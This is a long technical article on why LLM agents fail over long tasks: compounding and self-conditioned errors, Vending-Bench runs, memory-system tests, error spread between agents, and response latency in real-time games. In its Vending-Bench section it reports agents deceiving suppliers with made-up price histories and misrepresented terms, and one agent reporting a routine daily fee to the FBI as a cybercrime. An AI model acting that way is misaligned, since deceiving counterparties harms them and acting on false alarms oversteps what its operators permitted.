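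It also fails when errors depend on one another. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one run out of ten and gets every tenth step of that run wrong, but makes no errors in the other nine runs. Its average reliability is still 99 percent, but it completes 100 steps in about 90 percent of runs, instead of the 37 percent expected if errors were independent. Dependence can also make finishing less likely. If reliability is 99 percent for the first 50 steps and then falls to 98 percent as the record grows, the chance of finishing drops to 22 percent.

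### Models that err more after seeing their errors

To test whether reliability falls during a task, Sinha and colleagues designed one that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn it receives one word and must look up its number and add it to a running total. The total is in effect a written belief state of one number.

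They tested this on two families of freely available models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Under the formula, that corresponds to a reliability of about 95 percent per step. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on, so the assumption of constant reliability did not hold.

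Models might do worse as a task goes on because the record gets longer, or because seeing their own earlier mistakes leads them to make more. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the record had no errors, which shows an effect of length. It fell further as they added more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because a language model learns to continue a text in the way it has been going.

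Larger models stayed accurate for longer. When the record contained no errors, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Self-conditioning starts only after the first mistake, so it cannot reduce the chance of a run with no mistakes. But it makes recovery from mistakes harder, and most practical tasks depend on recovery.

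Reasoning models did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for success instead of continuing a pattern. The software also removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the record, which may explain the result.

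Telling a model to check its previous answer before each step worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models in early turns but filled their context windows sooner, after which their accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Cutting the record down to the last few turns helped, at least for Gemma3-12B, because the record then contained fewer of the model's old mistakes. This worked because the running total contains everything the model needs for the next step. The relief valve's jam is different, since no later pressure reading contains it. A short record also prevents the model from correcting a wrong total, because the words that went into it are gone. Any written belief state carries the same risk. If the valve agent writes "valve closed" by mistake and then drops the original observation, it will keep copying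 the mistake forward.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions recent models could do in one go with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The model receives all the words at once in this test, and nothing changes until it has finished, so the test measures sustained calculation more than memory across a long series of observations.

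The evidence linking self-conditioning to ordinary agent work is weaker. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed runs annotated by other researchers and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 48 percent of failures in the simulated household, 33 percent in a simulated web shop and 20 percent in a test of general assistants. They caution that correct steps are hard to identify in such tasks. An agent may also repeat a useless search simply because it has found no alternative.

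### Running a vending machine for a year

Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can run a small simulated vending machine business for months. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day. Its tasks are all easy: it orders goods by email, has them stocked in the machine and sets the prices. In the original version from February 2025, Backlund and Petersson gave the model the last 30,000 tokens of its history and three kinds of external memory, and limited each run to 2,000 messages.

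Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with cash and stock worth $2,218 on average over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, reached $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales, and every model had runs that went off course.

The failures usually began with a false belief about a delivery. A supplier's email gave an expected date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed that the goods had arrived. It got an error when it tried to stock the machine, because the delivery came later that day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, one Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent declared the business closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. An agent running on o3-mini began writing its commands as ordinary sentences and issued no working command for about 1,300 messages. Agents rarely recovered. In one recovery, a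 Gemini 2.0 Flash agent that had declared its business a failure noticed, more than 800 messages later, that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock, and it began selling again.

Backlund and Petersson argue that memory limits do not explain these breakdowns. When a model stopped making sales had almost no correlation (0.167) with when its 30,000-token window filled, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled. This is good evidence that growing input was not the only problem, but it does not rule out forgetting, because old text starts to drop out once the window is full, and seven of the nine models stopped selling only after that point. A second experiment is more persuasive, because GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of history than with 30,000 or 10,000, although forgetting should have affected it least with the largest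 window. However, GPT-4o mini was a weak model and had only five runs with each setting.

Newer models do far better. *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end, so the results are not directly comparable with those of the first version. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with an average of just over $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. By September, the leaderboard on the *Vending-Bench 2* page of Andon Labs, the company behind the test, listed GPT-6 Astra at $15,515, Claude Opus 5 at $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 at $10,937.

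The figure for GPT-6 Astra has a spread of plus or minus $1,074 over five runs. If one run had ended near the starting balance of $500, the spread would have been at least three times as large. This model's runs therefore do not seem to have collapsed like those of 2025, though five runs are too few to rule out a failure that happens once in fifty runs.

A higher balance on Vending-Bench does not prove that a model has a better memory. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports average balances over six runs of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which earned less than its predecessor, Opus 5. All three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, made up price histories and misrepresented agreed terms, which a supplier could easily mistake for forgetfulness. Too much trust can also lower a balance. Futurism reports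 that Andon Labs attributed GPT-5.1's weak result mainly to its excessive trust in suppliers, and that in one case it paid a supplier that had gone out of business.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result. The published results show no person earning this much, and the gap could come from bargaining or pricing as easily as from memory. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of vending operations, argues that final outcomes generally reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. It lists other tests that measure progress along the way or trace losses to particular actions.

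There is less evidence from real shops. Futurism describes a trial in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where one Claude agent ran a vending kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000 and ran out of money after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The agents managed the business poorly, but nothing in the account links this to lost information.

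### What memory systems store and fail to store

Developers can add a memory system to an agent. This program picks out facts from a conversation, saves them as short notes, updates the notes and retrieves them later. Most tests of such systems check only the final answer, so they don't show whether the system failed to save a fact, failed to update it, or had the fact but still answered incorrectly. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests each stage separately.

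One test dataset contains years of generated conversation between an assistant and 20 invented users, whose jobs, health, relationships and tastes change over time. Each user's conversations total about 160,000 tokens. A second version adds irrelevant dialogue to bring each user's total to a million. In both versions, the assistant sometimes mentions a false detail that the user does not confirm, and a good memory system should not save it. People who checked 700 of the sessions judged 95.7 percent of the material correct.

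The errors in the examples are ordinary. In one, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made her reconsider her earlier dislike of them, but the system saves that she dislikes parrots. In another, a user named Barbara announces her promotion to Senior Researcher, but when asked for her job title later, the system answers "Lead Research Scientist".

The table shows the results as percentages, first for 160,000 tokens and then for a million. It omits a variant of Mem0 that performed much like the standard version.

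| Memory system | Facts saved | False details ignored | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 → 3.2 | 56.8 → 87.7 | 25.5 → 1.5 | 53.0 → 28.1 |
| Memobase | 14.6 → 6.2 | 80.8 → 85.4 | 5.2 → 4.1 | 35.3 → 33.6 |
| MemOS | 74.1 → 81.9 | 44.9 → 28.9 | 62.1 → 65.3 | 67.2 → 64.4 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 → 53.0 | 51.8 → 36.9 | 16.4 → 17.0 | 54.1 → 53.8 |
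| Zep | not measured | not measured | 47.3 → 37.4 | 55.5 → 50.2 |

Systems that saved more facts also saved more falsehoods. MemOS kept more of what it should have than the other systems did, but with a million tokens it accepted 71 percent of the false details. It created 99,462 notes from conversations for which the test has about 15,000 reference entries. Mem0 wrote only 2,433 notes from a million tokens of mostly irrelevant conversation and ignored nearly all the details, both true and false.

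Updating was the weakest stage. Every system except MemOS missed more than half of the changes at both lengths, usually because it had never saved the original fact and so had nothing to update. Fewer than 2 percent of updates were wrong, but Chen and colleagues warn against finding this reassuring, because so few changes reached the updating stage.

A missing fact and a false one have different consequences. At 160,000 tokens, MemOS led to a wrong answer for 15.2 percent of the questions and no answer for another 17.6 percent. If the valve agent's memory returns nothing about the valve, a program can detect this and raise an alarm, but if it returns last week's note that the valve works, the agent will rely on it.

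The ranking calls for some caution because most of the researchers work at MemTensor, the company that develops the top-ranked system, MemOS. GPT-4o both wrote and graded the answers. A newer model might make better use of the same notes, but it could not recover a fact that the system never saved. The conversations are about personal lives, so the percentages cannot be applied to machine logs. Chen and colleagues did not test a model that read the whole conversation, so it is unclear whether any of these systems is better than a large context window.

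### How much of the problem is left

The agents in the bomb game lost everything older than two rounds unless they wrote it down, so the claim that language-model agents have no long-term memory was fair for them, but it is out of date for tasks of that size. The rules and two rounds fitted into 4,096 tokens, so a full game of 30 rounds would take at most about 61,000. The models that Backlund and Petersson tested in early 2025 already accepted between 100,000 and 2 million tokens. An agent today could keep the whole mission in its context, which would remove the most obvious reason for a written belief state.

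A larger window might not bring the other possible benefits. GPT-4 overlooked a map that was already in its window, and a larger window leaves more text to overlook. There has been progress on this point too. The large models in the addition task stayed almost perfect over 100 turns when the record contained no errors, and reasoning made the Qwen3 models resistant to their own earlier errors. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that a model can now run a simulated business for a year without breaking down. Neither those results nor HaluMem measures how often the newest models overlook a single important line in a very long record.

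On tasks that last days or weeks, even a million-token context window fills up, and the agent again depends on summaries or external memory. HaluMem used an older answering model, but its results give reason to doubt that a general-purpose memory system will keep the one line the agent needs.

The engineers at the tank do not have to rely on the agent's memory for facts they know are important. A program can read the valve's actual position from a sensor and put it at the end of every prompt, next to the question, so that it cannot drop out of the window or be distorted by a summary. The next reading also corrects any error in this line, whereas a belief state that the model writes itself has no such correction. But the engineers must know in advance which facts to include. If nobody thought to measure the wear on the seal, the agent's only record of it may be a remark that a technician made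 three days ago.

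## How one agent's error spreads to the others

In the earlier example, the gauge agent read 8.4 bar but sent "pressure 6.4 bar". The valve agent treated this message like any other observation and left the valve closed. Suppose the valve agent then reports "pressure normal, valve closed", and a third agent, the log agent, writes a short summary of both agents' messages for the whole team. Because the two messages agree, it writes "gauge and valve agents both confirm normal pressure". When the gauge agent next reads 8.5 bar, its context window also contains that summary, and the agent may dismiss the new reading as a glitch.

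All three agents have now reported normal pressure, but only the gauge agent had access to the gauge. The other two repeated its message in different words and added no evidence. An error can also spread through a plan. In the bomb-disposal game, an agent could announce a plan based on a false belief, and its teammates would read it alongside their own observations.

Errors spread easily through plain text because it omits what a reader needs to judge a claim. "Pressure 6.4 bar" looks the same whether the agent read it from the gauge a second ago, remembered it from an hour ago, copied it from another agent or guessed it. The log agent may also drop the gauge agent's doubts, shortening "probably about 6.4, the display is flickering" to "6.4". *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, in a chain of agents that estimated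 probabilities for prediction markets. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

### Whether errors grow along a chain

An error sometimes disappears when one agent passes its answer to another. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked false claims as answers passed from one model to the next. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. The first agent wrote about one of ten topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines or the Roman Empire. Each later agent received the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer.

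The researchers split each answer into individual factual claims. They used a program to compare each claim with a list of verified facts and a language model to judge whether the claim was supported. They combined the results into a hallucination score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more unsupported content. The average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains. Factual accuracy, which they scored separately, fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769.

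Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims between consecutive answers to see what became of them. The table shows the percentages.

| What happened to the claim | From first to second agent | From second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8 | 38.6 |
| Weakened, so that it came closer to the facts | 18.5 | 20.4 |
| False claim kept | 24.7 | 17.9 |
| False claim made worse | 8.9 | 5.6 |
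| Deleted | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| Correct claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Changed in meaning | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Correction was the most common outcome, but a third of these claims were still false and no weaker after the first handover. The deletions and the damage to correct claims help explain why accuracy fell along with the hallucination score.

Much of the reported improvement may come from the choice of models. In the main experiment, each model's average score exactly matches the average at one position, so GPT-5.3 seems always to have gone first and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA may simply write answers that score lower. A separate test is fairer because it used all six orders of the three models. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two, compared with 0.417 when it worked alone. Reading two earlier answers lowered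 its score by about a fifth and hardly changed its accuracy.

A single agent that could consult retrieved documents did about as well. Its hallucination score was 0.333 in one comparison and 0.352 in another, and the paper does not explain the difference. It was more accurate than the three-agent chain in both comparisons, so giving an agent access to documents may help as much as adding more agents.

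The topics also made errors easier to correct than they would be at the tank. A model has learned about photosynthesis in training and can recognise a false claim about it, whereas the valve agent's only source for the current pressure is the message. Jamshidi and colleagues planned to plant errors in early answers and to run chains of five and seven agents, but they report no results from these tests, so their evidence does not show how far a single plausible falsehood would spread down a long chain.

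### Why a majority can be wrong together

Developers can also have several agents answer the same question and take the majority's answer. Suppose three agents judge whether the tank's pressure is too high, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

The vote reduces the error rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. Now suppose that all three rely on the gauge agent's message, which is false 10 percent of the time, and that they make no other errors. Whenever the message is false, all three are wrong, so the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time. Adding more voters who rely on the same message does not help. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem either, because each is still right 90 percent of the time.

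Most real teams probably fall between these cases. If the shared message is false 5 percent of the time, and independent errors raise each agent's total error rate to 10 percent, the majority is wrong about 5.8 percent of the time. The shared message accounts for 5 of those 5.8 percentage points.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes making systems reliable through redundancy and consensus rather than better individual agents. At the tank, this could work if each agent read a separate gauge, but it would help little if they all read the same message. Agents running on the same model might also misread separate gauges in the same way.

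Discussion before a vote can make the result worse by removing the disagreement that the vote relies on. In another prediction-market case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer*, agents criticised one another's estimates, and a correct minority view disappeared.

### How the structure of a team affects its errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares team structures. The December 2025 version covered 180 configurations, each a combination of a model, a team structure and a test, and a revised version covers 260. The six tests involve web browsing, financial analysis, crafting objects in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and tasks at a computer terminal. The nine models range up to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget,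 so each team had to divide its budget among its members.

In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their results without comparing them. In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with one another. In a centralised team, one agent, the orchestrator, assigns the work and checks the results. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the other agents exchange messages. The last column of the table is calculated from the success rates.

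| Structure | Tasks solved | "Error amplification" | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The revised paper defines the amplification figures, 17.2 and 4.4, as estimates of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites them alongside a theorem about how much more often a team fails than a single agent, but they cannot be ratios of that kind. Single agents failed 53.4 percent of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have failed less than twice as often. The revised paper puts the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3, although the average success rates give a ratio close to 1 for every structure except the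 independent team.

The figure of 17.2 also does not measure the effect of false messages, because the agents in an independent team do not exchange messages. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for the teams' other measured properties, amplification had no significant effect on success. They conclude that efficiency and coordination overhead explain the differences between team structures better than the spread of errors does.

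In the same study, teams made fewer factual errors than a single agent when an orchestrator checked the work or the agents debated it. The reduction averaged 22.7 percent and reached 31.4 percent in financial analysis, where figures are easier to verify. Independent teams, which had no such checks, made 4.6 percent more errors than a single agent.

Checking helped most when an agent had left out something already established. Single agents made this kind of error at rates of 15.8 to 25.2 percent and independent teams at 24.1 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for centralised teams and 11.2 percent for decentralised ones. But more communication sometimes led to more errors. Hybrid teams made more numerical errors than single agents because rounding errors passed from one agent to the next. Agents in hybrid teams also misread messages or interfered with one another's work at a rate of 12.4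 percent, compared with 1.8 percent in centralised teams.

Fewer factual errors did not lead to more completed tasks overall, because the effect of using a team depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could examine different sources in parallel, centralised teams solved 63.1 percent of tasks, compared with 34.9 percent for single agents. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, centralised teams solved 28.2 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for single agents. In one example, one agent looked up a recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the only necessary work. The teams did worse in Minecraft because they used part of a fixed budget on coordination, so this result is not evidence that a false statement spread.

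The study's most robust finding is that adding agents brings little benefit once a single agent solves more than about 45 percent of the tasks. Newer models pass that level on more kinds of work, so teams of agents may become less useful as models improve. Kim and colleagues also tested their predictions on later models, but only for web browsing.

### What the failure counts leave out

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined how existing teams fail in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They developed a list of 14 kinds of failure from a close reading of 150 logs. A language model then labelled a larger set, which in the version of October 2025 contains 1,642 logs from seven software frameworks for building teams. The failures fall into three categories:

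| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores its task instructions or its assigned role |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent withholds information or does not ask for clarification |
| Task verification | 23.5% | The team stops too early or approves a wrong result |

In an earlier version based on 210 logs, the shares were 41.8, 36.9 and 21.3 percent. Most of the teams ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the shares describe an older generation of agents.

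None of the 14 kinds is a false statement that one agent passes to another. *LumiMAS* (2025), a system for monitoring teams, classifies hallucination under several of them, including losing the context of a conversation and acting against one's own reasoning. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which reproduces the shares for each kind, lists ignoring another agent's input at 1.9 percent. The valve agent at the tank made the opposite error by trusting the other agent too much. The shares therefore don't measure how often errors spread through messages.

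The labels given to failures are uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for teams of agents, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal and that different language models may assign different causes to the same failure.

Teams whose members hold private information may fail in other ways. Cemri and colleagues studied teams that shared an orchestrator and a workspace, according to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026). When each agent has its own context, the team has no shared conversation history to lose, but other failures get worse or appear for the first time. The tank's agents are closer to this arrangement, because only the gauge agent can read the pressure.

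Poor checking persists in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the same categories to runs by three of them. Gemini-3-Flash wrongly approved a result in 66 percent of its failed runs and 14 percent of its successful ones. The figures were 83 and 43 percent for Kimi-K2, and 94 and 50 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. They link bad checks to failure in agent runs in general, but do not isolate errors that came from a teammate.

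### What a message should carry

A structured report replaces free text with fixed fields. The gauge agent's message could list the quantity, value, source and time, for example "pressure, 8.4 bar, gauge 1, 12:00:00", and mark the value as measured, inferred or repeated. The interface should fill in as many fields as it can, because a model can invent a time or a source as easily as a pressure. A field for certainty is less dependable, because only the model can fill it in and training may have made it sound confident.

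With these fields, a program can catch errors that it would miss in plain text. It can reject a reading that is too old. If every report also includes the number of the reading it relies on, the program can check whether all three reports of normal pressure rely on the same reading and, if so, count them as one piece of evidence. But a well-formed report can contain a false value. Cemri and colleagues found that common message formats were not enough by themselves to prevent failures.

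Strict formats can also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025), a collection of software for testing teams of agents, examined one framework running on Qwen-2.5-14B, a small and now old model. Formatting problems made up 22 to 57 percent of the framework's errors, depending on the test. Newer models may do better, but the engineers at the tank would still have to decide what happens when the interface can't read a message.

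Agents depend less on one another's messages when they share a record of the system's state. A program writes each gauge reading and valve position into a table that every agent can read. If the gauge agent's message gives 6.4 bar but the table shows 8.4, the valve agent and the rest of the team can see the contradiction. A false entry in the table would reach every agent at once, so only this program should be able to write measured values, and agents should record their conclusions in separate fields. Detecting a broken gauge would still require a second gauge for comparison.

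### Checkers with their own access

A checker is useful only if it can detect the errors that matter. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* models a team in which *n* agents each do a separate part of a task and make an error with probability *p*. The task fails if any error survives. If the errors are independent and a checker catches each one with probability *d*, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = 1 - \bigl(1 - p(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

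If three agents are each wrong 10 percent of the time, as a group they fail in 27.1 percent of tasks without a checker. A checker that catches three in four errors reduces this to 7.3 percent.

The value of *d* depends on what the checker can see. A checker that reads only the team's messages can notice when they contradict each other, but "pressure 6.4 bar" and "valve closed" don't, so *d* is close to zero for that error however capable the checker is. A checker that can read the gauge itself can compare the reported 6.4 bar with the actual reading of 8.4 and stop the message.

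Cemri and colleagues found that the checks in existing teams were often superficial. When they added a check of whether the result met the task's overall goal, task success rose by 15.6 percent. Testing each agent's output separately would not have the same effect. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which argues for human judgment in autonomous systems, points out that accidents can arise from interactions between controllers even when every component works as designed. At the tank, the gauge agent may report correctly and the valve agent may give the right command, but the pressure keeps rising because the technician has closed a pipe downstream. A program can detect this only by comparing the pressure before and after the command.

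A program can make such comparisons quickly. If the checker is another language model, the valve has to wait for its answer too.

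## Acting too late because the world changes while the model computes

Each message and check in a team of agents takes time, and the environment keeps changing in the meantime. An agent with the right facts and reliable teammates can therefore still fail if its answer comes too late. In the tank example, the relief valve opens 23 seconds after the gauge reading, and the tank bursts after 36.

### Where the time goes

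The action age is a sum of smaller delays:

$$A = t_{\text{read}} + N\tau + t_{\text{tools}} + t_{\text{network}} + t_{\text{effect}}$$

The model first processes the text in its context window, which takes time $t_{\text{read}}$. It then writes *N* tokens at τ seconds each, including any reasoning before the answer. Tool calls and network traffic add their own delays. These four terms make up the response latency. The last term covers any wait until the environment next accepts an action, plus the seconds the valve takes to open.

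When a model reasons at length, most of the delay comes from writing. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, timed DeepSeek's models through the company's own service and found that running time rose almost linearly with the number of tokens, by 0.0473 seconds per token. At the tank, the other delays add up to 11 seconds, which leaves the valve agent 25 seconds before the tank bursts. At DeepSeek's speed, it could write about 530 tokens, or 400 words, in that time, including its reasoning.

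### A safe turn that kills the snake

In the game Snake, the player steers a snake around a board to collect food. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the snake moves one square at each *tick* of the game's clock, every 667 milliseconds. The snake keeps going in the same direction until it receives a new one. Some of the food is a decoy that kills the snake.

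At tick 201, an agent reads the board and chooses to turn left, which is a safe move from the snake's current square. The answer takes 824 milliseconds to arrive. Tick 202 comes first, and the snake moves one square down. The turn can take effect only at tick 203, and from the new square it leads straight into a decoy.

If the agent's observation dates from the moment of tick 201, the action age is two full ticks, or 1,334 milliseconds. The last 510 of these are spent waiting for the next tick. For a response latency *L* and a tick of length *T*,

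$$A = T \times \left\lceil \frac{L}{T} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Small improvements in speed can therefore make no difference at all. An answer 150 milliseconds faster would still have missed tick 202, but one 160 milliseconds faster would have caught it and the snake would have turned safely.

### Telling a late action from a wrong one

In a turn-based test, the snake would have waited and the same answer would have been a good move. To find out whether delay caused a failure, researchers have to run the same task with and without it. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer screen. In its Paused condition, the screen waits for the agent. In the Live and Replay conditions, the screen keeps changing. Live accepts an action only if it is still valid when the application receives it, while Replay accepts any action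 that was valid for the agent's original observation. If an agent succeeds in Replay and fails in Live, its choice was correct, but the screen changed before the application received the action.

In one task, an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B had to respond to a notification that disappears after 4 seconds. It identified the right target but took 5.3 seconds, so it failed every Live trial, though it succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial. In two other tasks, one with a moving balloon and one with a trading signal that reverses, the agent answered before the deadline, but its success rate still fell from 100 percent to zero.

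The balloon had moved by the time the agent clicked. In a further test, the researchers kept the response time the same but changed which observation supplied the click's coordinates. At the higher balloon speeds, clicks based on the original observation always missed, while clicks based on the latest observation before the agent committed to the action always hit. A program can therefore correct some late actions by updating their details just before acting. This works as long as the decision is still right. If a trading signal has reversed, for example, the agent has to decide again.

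An agent can also look at the screen too early. Su and colleagues point out that a page may stop moving briefly while it loads, so an agent that waits for the screen to stop moving can read a half-loaded page. Waiting longer leaves the agent idle. They propose a program that chooses when the agent looks. Their measure of waste includes idle time and a fixed penalty for each step the agent spends on a premature observation or a stale action.

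Most tests of agents avoid these problems by pausing while the model computes. In nine of the 14 earlier tests that Pan and colleagues list, the environment never changes during that time. The bomb-disposal game and Vending-Bench also paused, so slow answers did not lower their scores.

### Counting time in tokens

Wen and colleagues built Real-Time Reasoning Gym from three games that continue while the agent computes. In Freeway the agent crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake it collects food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked it makes soup with a scripted partner. Time is measured in tokens, so the results do not depend on hardware speed. The game advances one step after every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the setting. If the agent has not chosen a move by then, by default it continues in the same direction in Freeway and Snake and stands still in Overcooked.

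One study compared two simple agent designs. The planning agent runs on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and reasons for as long as it needs before producing a series of moves. The reactive agent runs on DeepSeek-V3 and chooses a move at every step without long reasoning.

The AgileThinker design runs a planning model and a reactive model in parallel. The planning model reasons without interruption about a snapshot of the game. Towards the end of each step, the reactive model takes in the latest state and the planning model's output so far, then chooses a move. In one game of Snake, the reactive agent on its own went for the nearest food and hit an obstacle three steps later. The planning agent identified the trap but was still working on an old position. In AgileThinker, the reactive model used the warning in the unfinished plan and moved towards safer food.

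The table shows scores from 0 to 1 at medium difficulty, averaged over the three games. The times assume the speed that Wen and colleagues measured.

| Tokens per step | Time per step | Planning agent | Reactive agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 25 minutes | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 13 minutes | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 6 minutes | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 3 minutes | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

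The reactive agent was fast enough for every time limit but did poorly on hard games. At 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

The time limits are very long, as the second column shows. The tightest setting allows 189 seconds per step, more than five times as long as the tank takes to burst. Even a service ten times as fast would need 19 seconds for 4,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues also ran the games in real time to check their method, giving each step six minutes. AgileThinker kept its advantage in those runs, but crossing one lane of a real road takes far less than six minutes.

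Running two models takes more computing power, but this mattered little in the games, because AgileThinker did almost as well when its two models took turns on the same capacity. A bigger obstacle is that the reactive model has to read the planner's unfinished reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not make available for their models.

The design also did worse than a single agent when there was a lot of time per step or very little. With 32,000 tokens per step, the planning agent alone scored 0.96 at Snake, against 0.83 for the design. When Wen and colleagues repeated the test on hard games with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 and only 4,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent alone did slightly better in Freeway and Overcooked, probably because the planner had written too little in that time to be useful.

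Stopping a reasoning model early to save time worked poorly. When the researchers cut DeepSeek-R1 off at 4,000 tokens and forced it to answer, it scored about 0.01 because its unfinished reasoning rarely led to a meaningful move.

### Six games that keep running

RealtimeBench, the test by Pan and colleagues, measures time in real seconds. A different test with almost the same name, *Realtime-Bench* (2026), can run in real time, by token count or paused, and substitutes a "wait" action when the model produces no valid action.

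RealtimeBench has 180 tasks, 30 in each of six types of game. The agent receives a text description of the game and a list of legal actions. While it computes, the game continues with the agent's last command. The score, from 0 to 100, is the furthest progress in a game as a percentage of a target. In the platform game Mario, for example, the target is 3,200 pixels, so an agent that reaches 800 pixels and then dies scores 25.

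Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that takes about 19 seconds on average to respond, with Jev, a decision model that takes about half a second. Each model played ten test tasks per game type, first with the game paused during each answer and then while it kept running.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario (running and jumping) | 48.20 | 6.20 | 29.31 | 21.78 |
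| Snake | 42.71 | 0.12 | 39.65 | 14.98 |
| Tetris (placing falling pieces) | 57.08 | 0.00 | 26.65 | 17.73 |
| Temple (dodging obstacles) | 43.91 | 0.63 | 25.70 | 10.86 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.00 | 0.10 | 41.59 | 8.63 |
| Bird (flapping through gaps) | 33.20 | 2.00 | 6.93 | 7.07 |
| Average | 43.85 | 1.51 | 28.31 | 13.51 |

With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol played better than Jev in five of the six. When the games ran in real time, its average score fell by 97 percent and Jev's fell by about half. The target in Snake is 85 pieces of food, so a score of 0.12 means GPT-6.1-sol ate one piece in ten games. Its median response time in Snake was 14 seconds, during which the snake made 21 moves in its last direction.

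Speed alone was not enough for a high score either. JevK5 4B, the fastest of the 13 models at a quarter of a second, averaged 7.42. StartLux 27B had the best average without extra teaching, 16.62, although it was one of the slower decision models at 0.82 seconds. Two language models that their makers advertise as fast, MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, scored only 5.95 and 2.44.

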